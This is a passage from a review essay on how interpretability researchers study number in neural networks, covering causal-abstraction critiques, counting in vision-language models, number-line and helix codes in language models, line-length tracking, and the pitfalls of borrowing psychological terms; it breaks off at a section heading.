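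- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the program's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Different inputs produce different activity, so an unrestricted map can in effect work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activity, compute the value the program's variable should have, and after a swap produce activity that leads to the output the program requires. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

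Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained flexible maps in practice, using Pythia language models and indirect object identification, the name task described earlier. The maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In another experiment, a flexible map scored over 80 per cent on a small, untrained network meant to judge whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. With linear maps, scores on the name task followed the model's accuracy more closely as it learned, although they were sometimes higher.

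The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think a network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed way to do so.

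Psychologists who compare networks with people face a similar trade-off. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that flexible linear fits help networks predict human behaviour but make it harder to identify which network is the right model.

### Should an alignment also predict something new?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the general approach but accept the theorem. In their view, a network implements a program whenever a suitable map exists, because the map lets a researcher control the network's behaviour. But they deny that every such program explains the network, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

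Their example is a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can say whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. A map that only memorised the original examples would give no reason to expect this.

The flexible maps failed on new names, which shows that testing a map on new examples can expose a bad one. For a counting network, researchers could learn the map from swaps of counts up to ten and test it on larger counts. But the flexible maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the new examples have to differ from the training examples in a way that matters. The test also wouldn't rule out the linear map for two counters in the invented network with units U and V. That map would work for numbers of any size because V contains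 the missing information.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real language models in *Parasite Features*. They call a variable a "parasite feature" if a map creates it by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. To make one deliberately, they searched Pythia for a variable that would make the verb plural when the subject was a woman. English has no such rule, but with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a variable that changed the verb as the rule would predict when its value was swapped.

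They found another in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. The supposed variable records whether to carry a one, as in 27 + 64. Swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted, but removing the two dimensions the map used lowered accuracy only to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally rely on those dimensions, although it might have compensated for their loss.

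Swaps can also mislead by putting a network into a state it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, produce such states. These states are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part of the activity. But they can also activate a pathway the network does not normally use, which may happen to give the answer the researcher expects.

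To find out how often this misleads researchers, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behave as before, but an unusual swap can activate them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether a successful swap had depended on them. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", three kinds of planted pathway dominated 81 to 100 per cent of the successes of distributed alignment search, which is trained to produce the right output by whatever pathway works.

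Measuring how far a swapped state was from normal activity did not reliably reveal the problem. Liu and Chen had more success by restricting later units to their range in normal runs with the same answer, then checking how much of the decision remained. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

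In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successful swaps depended on units outside their usual range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task, but only when the search excluded the directions most likely to carry the real variable. This visible kind of error therefore seems rare in ordinary use, but it is unknown how often the less visible kind occurs.

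The check would not catch the mistaken second counter in the network with units U and V, because the swap from ten items to five produces a normal state, the same one the network reaches after being shown five items and producing three. Removal would catch it, because the network would still stop at the right time if a researcher fixed V at its average value, whereas a network that compared two separate counts would make mistakes if it lost the information that distinguishes them.

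## What have these tools found in language and vision-language models?

The networks that Grant and colleagues analysed were small and had only one task. Large models learn to handle number as a by-product of much broader training, and number appears in their inputs in many forms, such as objects in a picture, written digits, and the length of a line of text. In each case researchers know the correct number, but they still have to find out where the model represents it and how the model uses it.

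### Does the probe read number or area?

A vision-language model has two main parts. The vision encoder divides an image into small squares, called patches, and produces a list of activations for each. The language model takes these lists together with a question and writes the answer. A wrong count could come from either part, and Fu and colleagues designed their benchmark to find out which.

Their images show between 1 and 100 items on a white background, in six conditions.

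| Condition | What the images contain |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Apples, butterflies or human figures, each covering 2,500 pixels |
| Size-incongruent | Items that shrink as their number grows, so that together they always cover 250,000 pixels |
| Space-incongruent | Baseline-sized items inside an outline of roughly constant length, so larger sets are more crowded |
| Texture-ablated | Plain coloured silhouettes in place of the baseline items |
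| Shape-ablated | Coloured dots in place of the silhouettes |
| Color-ablated | Grey dots in place of the coloured ones |

The models chose their answers from the 12 numbers in the benchmark, so random guessing would score about 8 per cent. Three of the seven models scored between 15.6 and 27.2 per cent, and the other four between 71.3 and 84.0. These four averaged 95 per cent for 1 to 4 items, 86 per cent for 5 to 20 and 52 per cent for larger sets. They did about as well on size-incongruent images (79.1 per cent) as on the baseline (77.8), so they were evidently not judging number by total area.

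Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes on each layer's activity. The probes could decode number early in the vision encoder, in both strong and weak models. In the last layers of the language model, number could still be decoded in the strong models but became harder to decode in the weak ones. The researchers conclude that the models differ mainly in how the language model turns a representation of number into an answer.

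The probe's training images weaken this conclusion. They came from the shape-ablated condition, where every dot is the same size, so the total coloured area is enough to identify the number. Seven dots cover 17,500 pixels, for example, and eleven cover 27,500. One version of the probe was also trained on the average of all the patches' activations. If each patch's activations reflect how much colour the patch contains, their average reflects the total area. The probe could then get all 12 numbers right from an encoder that does not represent number.

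The size-incongruent condition could test whether the probe relies on area instead of number. Its items always cover 250,000 pixels in total, the same area as 100 dots in the probe's training images, so a probe that relies on area should output "100" whether the picture contains two items or 74. The test images should contain dots, because a probe trained on dots might fail on butterflies for other reasons. An encoder with random weights would again be a useful baseline.

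If the early probe detects area rather than number, the weak models may never form a usable representation of number, and the problem could be in their vision encoders after all. The strong models' answers do not settle this, because the models produce them at the end of processing.

### Counting stones on a Go board

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, investigated the same question with a small model they trained from scratch. It had to count the black stones on a Go board, a 19 by 19 grid, and ignore the white ones. Each stone filled exactly one patch. The model also learned to count characters in text, with examples that went up to 99, but no board in training had more than 49 black stones.

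The model was right on every board with up to 49 black stones and wrong on every board with 50 or more. Yet it could count 99 characters, so it could produce the larger numbers. When it failed, it tended to answer 49, give a small number such as 5 or 6, or give no answer.

To test what the vision encoder had retained, Pang and colleagues trained a probe to decide whether a single patch contained a black stone. They applied it to all 361 patches and counted the positive results. The count was correct for boards with up to 120 stones, which they take as evidence that the encoder represents quantity well beyond the range of its training.

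But the researchers added up the probe's detections themselves. For a board with 75 stones, the probe gives 75 separate detections, and nothing in the network needs to represent "75". A classifier applied to the raw pixels of each square could do the same. The result shows that the encoder keeps the stones distinct, which counting requires, but not that it has counted them. The researchers also used this kind of probe on the language model's layers, and its success there has the same limitation.

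A comparison task gives better evidence, because the model itself has to answer. Pang and colleagues trained it to judge whether a board and a string of characters contained the same number of items, again with no more than 49 stones. With 50 to 99 stones, it was still right more than 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, so some information about the total must reach the output. That information could be approximate, since a rough estimate is enough to reject a pair with very different numbers.

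The researchers also masked up to five patches in which the probe had found black stones, so that the model could not attend to them. If the model counts these stones, masking three should lower its answer by exactly three. The answer fell by the number of stones masked almost every time for up to three stones, slightly less often for four, and in about three quarters of cases for five.

This establishes that the answer depends on the masked patches, which no probe could show. It is weaker evidence of how the model combines them. Masking a patch removes everything the model has about that position, much like taking the stone off the board. The answer would drop by one whether the model tallied stones one by one or divided the total black area by the area of a stone. Pang and colleagues also ran the test only on boards with up to 49 stones, where the model counts correctly, so the test cannot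 explain why counting fails on boards with more.

They propose that the model has separate systems for visual and textual number, with no connection for quantities it has never seen paired. As evidence, they report that the sets of attention heads essential for the two tasks did not overlap in 73.58 per cent of cases. But the language part of this model has only two layers with two heads each. If each task needed one head, chosen at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75 per cent of the time. If each needed two, the figure would be 17 per cent. The reported percentage therefore means little unless we know how many heads each task required.

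Pang and colleagues repeated the probing with smaller boards on Qwen3-VL-32B, a large open model in practical use. The model's answers became unreliable above about five stones and were almost never right by 15, while the probe stayed more than 99 per cent accurate through the first 40 layers of the language model. They did not repeat the masking, so the evidence for this model comes only from probes and behaviour.

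### How current models count

Accuracy depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.0 per cent on Fu and colleagues' multiple-choice benchmark, where the options above 20 were 29, 46, 74 and 100, so a reasonable estimate was enough to choose between them. Jia, Geng and colleagues asked for the exact number without giving options in *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), and the same model was reliable only up to six dots.

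They tested nine models on arrays of dots and on two sets of photographs. The "Reliable" column in the table gives the largest number of dots up to which a curve fitted to the model's accuracy stays at or above 80 per cent. The other columns give the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Reliable up to | Photographs of 2 to 10 objects | Photographs of 8 to 80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
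| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 dots | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 65.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62.2% | 11.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 58.9% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74.4% | 22.0% |

Some of these limits are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval is 50 to 200 dots for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 to 20 for Grok 4.20. Even so, vision-language models in general are no longer limited to counting four or five things. Developers have released stronger models since, so current models can do at least as well as the best results here. Crowded photographs are still hard, and the two best models got only about 20 per cent right when there were more than 60 objects.

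The strongest models also reason at length before they answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash generated a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 for images of 150 dots. An explanation of how it counts would have to cover that whole sequence, not just a single pass through the network.

When asked to write out its reasoning, the model used more than one procedure. In six of 30 replies about images with at least 80 dots, it counted row by row and was right every time. In the other 24, it divided the image into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates, which gave the exact answer only eight times.

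### A record of each step

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to make counting observable. They let the models place numbered tags on an image, inspect the result, and either add more tags or answer, much as a child points at objects while reciting number words. Because they knew where every dot was, they could check each step as well as the total. They classified each tag as correct, a duplicate, or placed where there was no dot, and recorded which dots had no tag.

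Tagging seldom made the models more accurate. In the photographs of up to ten objects, only Qwen3-VL-32B clearly improved, from 65.6 to 78.9 per cent. With dots, tagging helped one model and harmed four. But the tags did show how the models miscounted. In the crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38.1 per cent of the objects and tagged only 4.4 per cent twice. Children who lose their place while counting also skip items more often than they count them twice.

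A model could have estimated a total first and then drawn that many tags. To test this, the researchers secretly deleted one correct tag after the model's first round of tagging. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced the missing tag in 84 per cent of runs, and in 84 per cent its final answer matched the number of tags then visible. Flash-Lite replaced the tag in 57 per cent of runs, but its answer matched the visible tags in 87 per cent. These two models evidently relied on the tags. GPT-5 mini replaced the tag in 33 per cent of runs, and when no tag was deleted, its answers often differed from the number of tags it had drawn.

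The tags show which objects the model has included, but not how the network finds an object or notices that one has no tag. Jia and colleagues' conclusion that, for models that can point accurately, the trace is the computation is therefore too strong. The tags also don't show what the model does when it answers without tagging, and Flash-Lite's results suggest that it does something different. With tags, it was right on 90.3 per cent of regular arrangements and 70.8 per cent of clustered ones. When it answered directly, it was right on 51.4 and 66.7 per cent, so the clustered dots became easier than the regular ones. A behavioural signature measured under one procedure would therefore be the wrong ground truth for the other.

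### A compressed line

Digits and number words convey number without any objects to count. Researchers have described two different shapes in how language models represent these numbers. One is a line on which larger numbers lie closer together, and the other is a set of circles on which the representation repeats as numbers increase.

| Number | Position on a logarithmic line | Angle on a circle that repeats every 10 |
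|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.85 | 252° |
| 8 | 0.90 | 288° |
| 17 | 1.23 | 252° |
| 70 | 1.85 | 0° |

On the line, 7 is near 8 and far from 70, and multiplying a number by ten always moves it the same distance. On the circle, each added unit turns the position by 36 degrees, so 7 and 17 are at the same point. A network can hold both codes because they can occupy different directions in its activity.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) report the compressed number line. They prompted six language models to repeat a number and recorded the activity just before the answer. The numbers came from groups around the powers of ten: 1 to 20, then 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on. They reduced the activity to one dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and measured how the distance between neighbouring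 groups changed. Their index is 10 if the numbers are evenly spaced and 1 if the scale is logarithmic.

With PCA, the six models had indices between 0.54 and 1.33. By the formula AlQuabeh and colleagues give, all six are much nearer to logarithmic than to linear spacing, although their paper describes the higher values as closer to linear. Llama 3.1 8B hardly kept the numbers in order, so its index means little.

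The result depends on how the researchers choose the direction. When AlQuabeh and colleagues switched from PCA to partial least squares, which looks for a direction that tracks the numbers themselves, the index for Mistral 7B rose from 1.05 to 14.87. They think PCA better preserves the model's own spacing because it doesn't use the right answers. That is reasonable, but PCA picks the direction with the most variation, which may also reflect something other than number.

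One candidate explanation is the number of digits. The numbers average 1.55 digits in the first group, 2.53 in the second and 3.53 in the third. These steps are almost equal, so a model that represented only length would get an index of about 1. To check for this, the researchers repeated the experiment with random strings of letters of different lengths. The strings formed no ordered line in GPT-2 Large, but in Pythia and Mistral they formed a compressed line, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between position and length.

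Fu and colleagues provide evidence that length is not the whole explanation. They gave the language parts of their seven models the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100. In the four stronger models, a logarithmic curve explained about 95 per cent of the variation in position along the main direction, and a straight line explained 73 per cent. If position depended only on the number of digits, it would change only at 10 and 100, and a logarithmic curve would explain about 55 per cent.

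Researchers disagree about whether language models encode number linearly, partly because they use "linear" in different ways. The probes in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) were linear, but they predicted the logarithm of each number, so their success is what a logarithmic number line would produce. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) adds that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, so a linear probe can work over that range even if the encoding is logarithmic.

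*Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) also found compressed lines in an older model, ALBERT. PCA placed the digits and the number words on two separate lines, both roughly in order, with the numbers above ten bunched together.

AlQuabeh and colleagues did not intervene on any of their models, so it is unknown whether the later layers use this line.

### Adding with circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a periodic code for numbers in GPT-J. They applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each interval, to the model's activity for the numbers 0 to 360, and found peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10. They then described each number by its position on a straight line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled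 spring.

Such a code lets a model add numbers by adding their angles, as on a clock. On the circle that repeats every 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle that repeats every 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 223.2 degrees, the position of 62. The line distinguishes 62 from 162, which has the same position on both circles. Circles that repeat more often are useful because they separate neighbouring numbers more widely. The numbers 61 and 62 are 36 degrees apart on the circle that repeats every 10, but only 3.6 degrees apart on the one that repeats every 100.

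Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this code with an interchange intervention on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted the activity for the right number, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. They inserted either the original activity or only the part that a simpler description captured.

| What they inserted into GPT-J | Rise in score for the right answer |
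|---|---|
| The full original activity | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The same number of PCA dimensions | 6.13 |
| A smooth polynomial curve | 3.09 |

The helix preserved most of what the model needed for addition. Removing it did about as much damage as removing all the activity at that position. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result was not just due to a helix being flexible enough to fit anything.

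The researchers found that in GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices of the two numbers to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into the answer. They could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices into one, which is the central step of the proposed algorithm. The helix also did worse than PCA on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it is probably not the only way the model represents numbers.

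Each method was poorly suited to detecting what the other found. AlQuabeh and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 40 consecutive numbers. In a group of 40, positions on the circle that repeats every 10 cancel out, because the numbers go around it exactly four times. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* planned to search for periodic structure only if smooth curves fitted the data badly. The curves fitted well, so the search wasn't run, but a good fit to a smooth curve doesn't rule out periodic structure.

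Kantamneni and Tegmark built a straight line into their description and fitted it to the numbers from 0 to 99, so they could not have discovered a compressed scale. They chose that range partly because values along GPT-J's main direction jump at 100, where a third digit appears. This jump is another sign that the number of digits affects the results.

### Tracking the length of a line

The most complete account of a number mechanism in a large language model concerns line length. In documents with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the next word will not fit. It receives tokens without character counts, so it has to compute the length itself. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they wrapped to widths of 15 to 150 characters.

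A linear probe applied after the first layers explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in the number of characters so far in the line. The average activity for the 150 possible counts followed a twisting curve through six dimensions, so the probe's accuracy did not mean that the model represented the count along a single direction. A method related to sparse autoencoders found ten features spread along this curve, each active over a certain range of counts. One responded to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activated both.

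The curve helps the model compare the count with the line width. Suppose each character moves a position around a circle by two degrees. A count of 45 is then at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. An attention head that rotates every count by ten degrees before comparing it with the width will match them best when five characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and width each lay along a single direction, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising as the line got longer instead of peaking near the end. The researchers found several heads that make this comparison, each most sensitive to a different number of remaining characters.

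They also traced the count to heads in the first two layers. Heads in the first layer estimate it by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate. Layers near the end of the model represent the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to separate words that fit from words that don't.

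Gurnee and colleagues checked this account with several interventions. When they removed the six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they replaced the average activity for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only those six dimensions.

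Their account also led to a new prediction. The heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attend instead to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the model stopped predicting the line break correctly. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction came mainly from code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect a good explanation to succeed on new inputs in this way.

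The researchers compare the ten features with place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location, and the features for remaining space with boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. They also note that the features for larger counts cover wider ranges, as number neurons do. They describe these parallels as suggestive but imperfect. The ranges may widen because each additional token adds some error to the model's estimate of length. But as with adding up dots, independent errors would make the ranges widen more slowly than Weber's law requires.

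Before reaching this account, the researchers used only probes and interventions and made little progress, although they knew the right answer for every line. They had looked for a single direction, and for quantities that combined position with line width, which the model represents separately. They learned what to look for from the sparse features. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on other models, such features again had peaked response curves, but automatically generated descriptions of them often missed their role in counting.

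### Known variables, partly known mechanisms

These studies give a benchmark many variables to use as ground truth, such as the number of items in an image, the value of a numeral, and the length of a line. They provide far less ground truth for testing claims about mechanisms. The line-length study comes closest, but it does not explain how the model determines a width when earlier lines differ in length. For addition, the evidence covers how models encode the inputs and outputs, but not how they compute the outputs from the inputs. For counting objects in images, researchers have identified some of the patches that a small model's answer depends on, but nobody has traced how a large model obtains the total.

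None of these mechanisms came from research on animals or infants, so an answer key based on them would be circular in the same way as existing tests on pretrained models. For example, a method based on sparse features would have an advantage if researchers had used sparse features to write the key. Tests like the one with "@@" reduce this problem because researchers can use any method to predict which insertions will disrupt the model, and then score the predictions against the model's behavior.

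## When does a term from psychology mislead about a network?

Researchers who study number in networks often borrow terms from psychology and neuroscience, such as "number sense", "number neuron", "subitizing" and "mental number line". Each term implies several things about a person or animal, but a network study usually measures only one or two of them. If readers assume the rest, the ground truth used to test interpretability methods could include claims about the network that nobody has checked.

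### What four borrowed terms imply

*The Challenge of Modeling the Acquisition of Mathematical Concepts* describes the *number sense* view as the claim that numerosity is a basic perceptual attribute, processed by a specialised and possibly innate system. In animals and infants, the term also suggests an ability that they use for their own purposes and that is not tied to one sense, since newborns matched sounds to shapes by number. In vision networks, researchers have mostly trained a classifier on the network's activity and measured how well it compares the number of items in two pictures. *Numerosity discrimination in deep neural networks* (Testolin, Zou and McClelland, 2020) states that its classifier is only a way to measure the precision of the network's representation, not a model of how people learn to give answers. This measurement does not show whether the network itself uses number,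 and a network that takes only images cannot match sounds to shapes.

A *number neuron* fires most for one preferred number, and in monkeys it fires less for that number when the animal makes a mistake. Nasr and colleagues call the units in their object-naming network "reminiscent of real number neurons". Those units also responded more weakly on error trials, but the errors came from a classifier that the researchers had added to the network. A neuron's firing also varies when an animal sees the same picture twice, whereas a standard convolutional network responds identically each time. The network's errors therefore come from differences between pictures, unless researchers add noise.

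Shangguan and colleagues use "number-selective" more broadly, for units whose activity rises or falls steadily with the count. Neuroscientists would call that a summation code. A reader who knows about number neurons in monkeys would expect the activity to peak at a particular count, but in these units it doesn't.

*Subitizing* in people involves speed as well as accuracy. A feedforward network takes the same number of steps for every picture, so researchers can compare only accuracy. The decline in accuracy that Zhang and Wu compared to subitizing may reflect their network's possible answers, which were one and the even numbers up to 30. The answer doubles from one to two to four, but eight is only a third larger than six, and 30 is only 7 per cent larger than 28, so a single approximate system would show the same decline. Zhang and Wu did not test whether the network follows individual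 items, as an object tracking system would, or whether its accurate range shrinks when the picture is harder to see, as it does in people.

A *mental number line* is an internal scale on which numbers lie in order, usually closer together as they get larger, and which people are thought to consult when they compare numbers. In *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2026) recovered such a line from ResNet-50 using multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together. They specified a one-dimensional arrangement, which would produce a line whatever the network had learned, so only the order and spacing of the numbers are informative. Shangguan and colleagues apply the term to distances between activity patterns, which need not lie on a line. Neither study tested whether the network uses a number's position on the line,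 and this is also unknown for the compressed lines in language models.

In people, the line often has a direction too. People who read from left to right tend to respond faster to small numbers on the left and large numbers on the right (the SNARC effect). In *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment*, Strock, Liu and colleagues trained a network to pick the larger of two numbers. At one stage it was more accurate when the larger number was on the right, and they suggest that a directional number line was emerging. A bias towards answering "right" would produce the same result. Asking for the smaller number would separate the two explanations. A biased network should then do better when the smaller number is on the right, while a network with a left-to-right line should still do better when it is on the left.

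### The same errors from different causes

*Discerning Quantity* cites a finding that changes in the size and spacing of dots affected networks and people in similar ways, and takes it as a sign that networks could develop numerical abilities. That conclusion is reasonable, but the finding doesn't justify inferring that networks and people use the same mechanism. A pattern of behaviour they share is evidence for a particular mechanism only if other mechanisms are less likely to produce it. Suppose a researcher thinks a dedicated number system is a third as likely as some general mechanism, and that either would produce ratio-dependent errors 90 per cent of the time. After seeing such errors, she should still think the number system is a third as likely as the general mechanism.

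Models of human number perception illustrate the problem because some built by hand, some trained on number and some trained without labels all fit the basic findings. *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models* (2021) compared two networks that can both discriminate numbers approximately, a generative network and a convolutional one trained to classify objects. When the researchers tried to teach both to recognise exact numbers, one did clearly better. They traced this to a difference in how specifically units in the last hidden layer responded, which had not shown up in the approximate task.

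Ratio-dependent error has at least three possible causes: limited capacity, the rarity of large numbers and noise. The most thorough study of capacity is by D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*. Rate-distortion theory describes the best trade-off between how much information a system keeps and how accurately it can reconstruct the original. They applied it to a network in which an encoder compresses each picture into 256 values and a decoder tries to redraw the picture from them. Training minimises

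reconstruction error + β × |R − C|,

where R is the amount of information in the compressed code, C is the capacity chosen by the researchers, and β sets how heavily training penalises a difference between them.

D'Amato and colleagues trained networks at 14 capacities, from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The 50,000 training pictures each contained 1 to 50 black squares, whose total area was roughly the same in every picture. After training, one linear readout estimated the number of squares and another classified it as above or below 25. They also trained versions of the smallest and largest networks that learned to redraw the pictures and output the number at the same time.

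| Training | Capacity (nats) | Average error of estimates | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing pictures | 50 | 5.08 | 0.39 |
| Redrawing pictures | 5,000 | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| Redrawing and reporting number | 50 | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| Redrawing and reporting number | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

In the networks trained only to redraw pictures, both kinds of error fell steeply as capacity increased, then levelled off. The researchers also used the method of DeWind and colleagues to measure how much number, size and spacing influenced comparisons. Networks with 300 to 1,000 nats of capacity resembled adults. Those with less capacity relied more on size, and those with more relied less on both size and spacing.

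Capacity therefore affects precision, but a tight limit does not seem necessary for Weber's law. D'Amato and colleagues calculated that specifying the position and size of one square takes about 13.18 nats. Fifty squares take 659 nats, or 511 after subtracting about 148 because their order doesn't matter. The largest network had nearly ten times this capacity, yet its errors still grew with the number of squares. All numbers were also equally common in training. The researchers conclude that Weber's law requires neither a specific limit on capacity nor a scarcity of large numbers.

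The 511-nat figure is for a perfectly efficient code, and D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that a network may need more. But the network that also learned to report number had the same 5,000 nats and less than half the other network's Weber fraction. Much of the other network's remaining error may therefore come from how its code is arranged, or from what a linear readout can extract, rather than from lost information.

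Their evidence for Weber's law is also limited. They estimated the Weber fraction by fitting a curve that assumes a logarithmic scale, and they used only one reference number, 25. Under Weber's law, the fraction should be the same at other reference numbers. A separate test of the largest network, on different pictures and with a reference of 14, gives a rough check. If the noise were the same size for every number, the fraction should rise from 0.11 at 25 to about 0.20 at 14. If the noise grew with the square root of the number, the fraction should rise to about 0.15. The measured value was 0.12, which is closest to the constant 0.11 expected under Weber's law, although the change of pictures could also have affected it.

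A second explanation, which Cheyette and Piantadosi built into their model, is that large numbers are rare. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2024), in *Estimating the distribution of numerosity and non-numerical visual magnitudes in natural scenes*, used AI models to find and outline the objects in two large collections of photographs. In both, frequency fell roughly as a power law as the number of objects increased, and only 0.08 per cent of images had more than 40 objects. Objects in larger sets also tended to be smaller and closer together, so a system could learn to use size and density as clues to number. Hou and colleagues caution that people choose what to photograph, so the collections may not match what infants or animals see.

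Testolin, Zou and McClelland trained networks on one set of images in which all numbers were equally common and on others in which small numbers were the most common. The frequency of each number affected what the networks learned, but the researchers think the networks' design may also contribute to Weber-like coding. Together with D'Amato and colleagues' result, this suggests that the frequency of small numbers can influence the errors but is not needed to produce them.

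Noise is a third possible cause, although *Quantum spin models for numerosity perception* (2022) notes that the neural mechanism behind Weber's law is not yet known. *Weber's law implies neural discharge more regular than a Poisson process* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2010) analyses what the law would require of the neurons whose firing determines a judgement. If their noise is independent, the law holds only for groups of fewer than about ten neurons. It can hold for groups of any size if the neurons' firing is weakly correlated and each fires more regularly than a purely random (Poisson) process. In this account, Weber's law comes from the statistics of firing and is little evidence of how the brain computes number.

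Researchers can separate these causes in a network by varying, one at a time, its capacity, how often each number appears in training, and the readout and its noise. They can also test a further implication of the human pattern. People are often said to show scalar variability, meaning that the spread of their repeated estimates of a number is proportional to the number. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), a preregistered study of transformers, reports that their representations of magnitude lack this property, so a compressed number line does not guarantee human-like noise.

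### People and networks on the same task

In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) had 40 students and 144 networks judge which of two pictures had more dots. Both groups were tested on pictures from the same collection, which contained 7 to 28 dots. Number, size and spacing varied independently. The networks first learned to reproduce images without labels, and the researchers then trained a linear classifier on their activity to make the judgment. They did this after one pass through the training images, when they called the networks "young", and again after 200 passes, when they called them "mature".

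The students were right 83 per cent of the time. Number influenced their choices most, but only five of the 40 showed no bias from size or spacing. To compare observers, the researchers treated the weights on number, size and spacing as the coordinates of an arrow. An observer who used only number would have an arrow along the number axis, at an angle of zero. Other features, such as the total perimeter of the dots, have their own axes in the same space.

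| Observers | Angle from number | Angle from total perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Young networks | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Mature networks | 4.5° | 16.0° |

Early in training, the networks' choices followed total perimeter more closely than number, and further training reversed this. Published data on people show a similar change between age four and adulthood, with more weight on number and less on size and spacing. This match is better evidence that the networks resemble people than a shared ratio effect is, because any of the networks' weights on these features could have differed from people's.

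Children might improve because their representation of number becomes sharper, or because they get better at ignoring irrelevant features. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues trained the classifier in the same way at both stages, so the networks' improvement must have come from their representations. A sharper representation is therefore enough to produce the pattern, but children could produce it in another way.

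D'Amato and colleagues found that lowering a network's capacity made its choices depend more on size, much as stopping the training early did. They suggest that limited capacity could explain dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects how people understand numbers. Less effective learning could also explain it, and the similarity in behaviour isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some of the results also fit poorly with human development. People, including infants and children, compare numbers better when they start with easy pairs, but training the classifier on easy pairs first helped only the mature networks, not the young ones. In the best-performing design, the correlation between the network's internal pattern of similarities and the pattern expected from number fell from 0.51 to 0.33 with training, even though its choices came to depend more on number. The researchers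 suggest that the mature network represents several features more separately. This is plausible, but nobody could have inferred it from the choices alone.

### How the argument becomes circular

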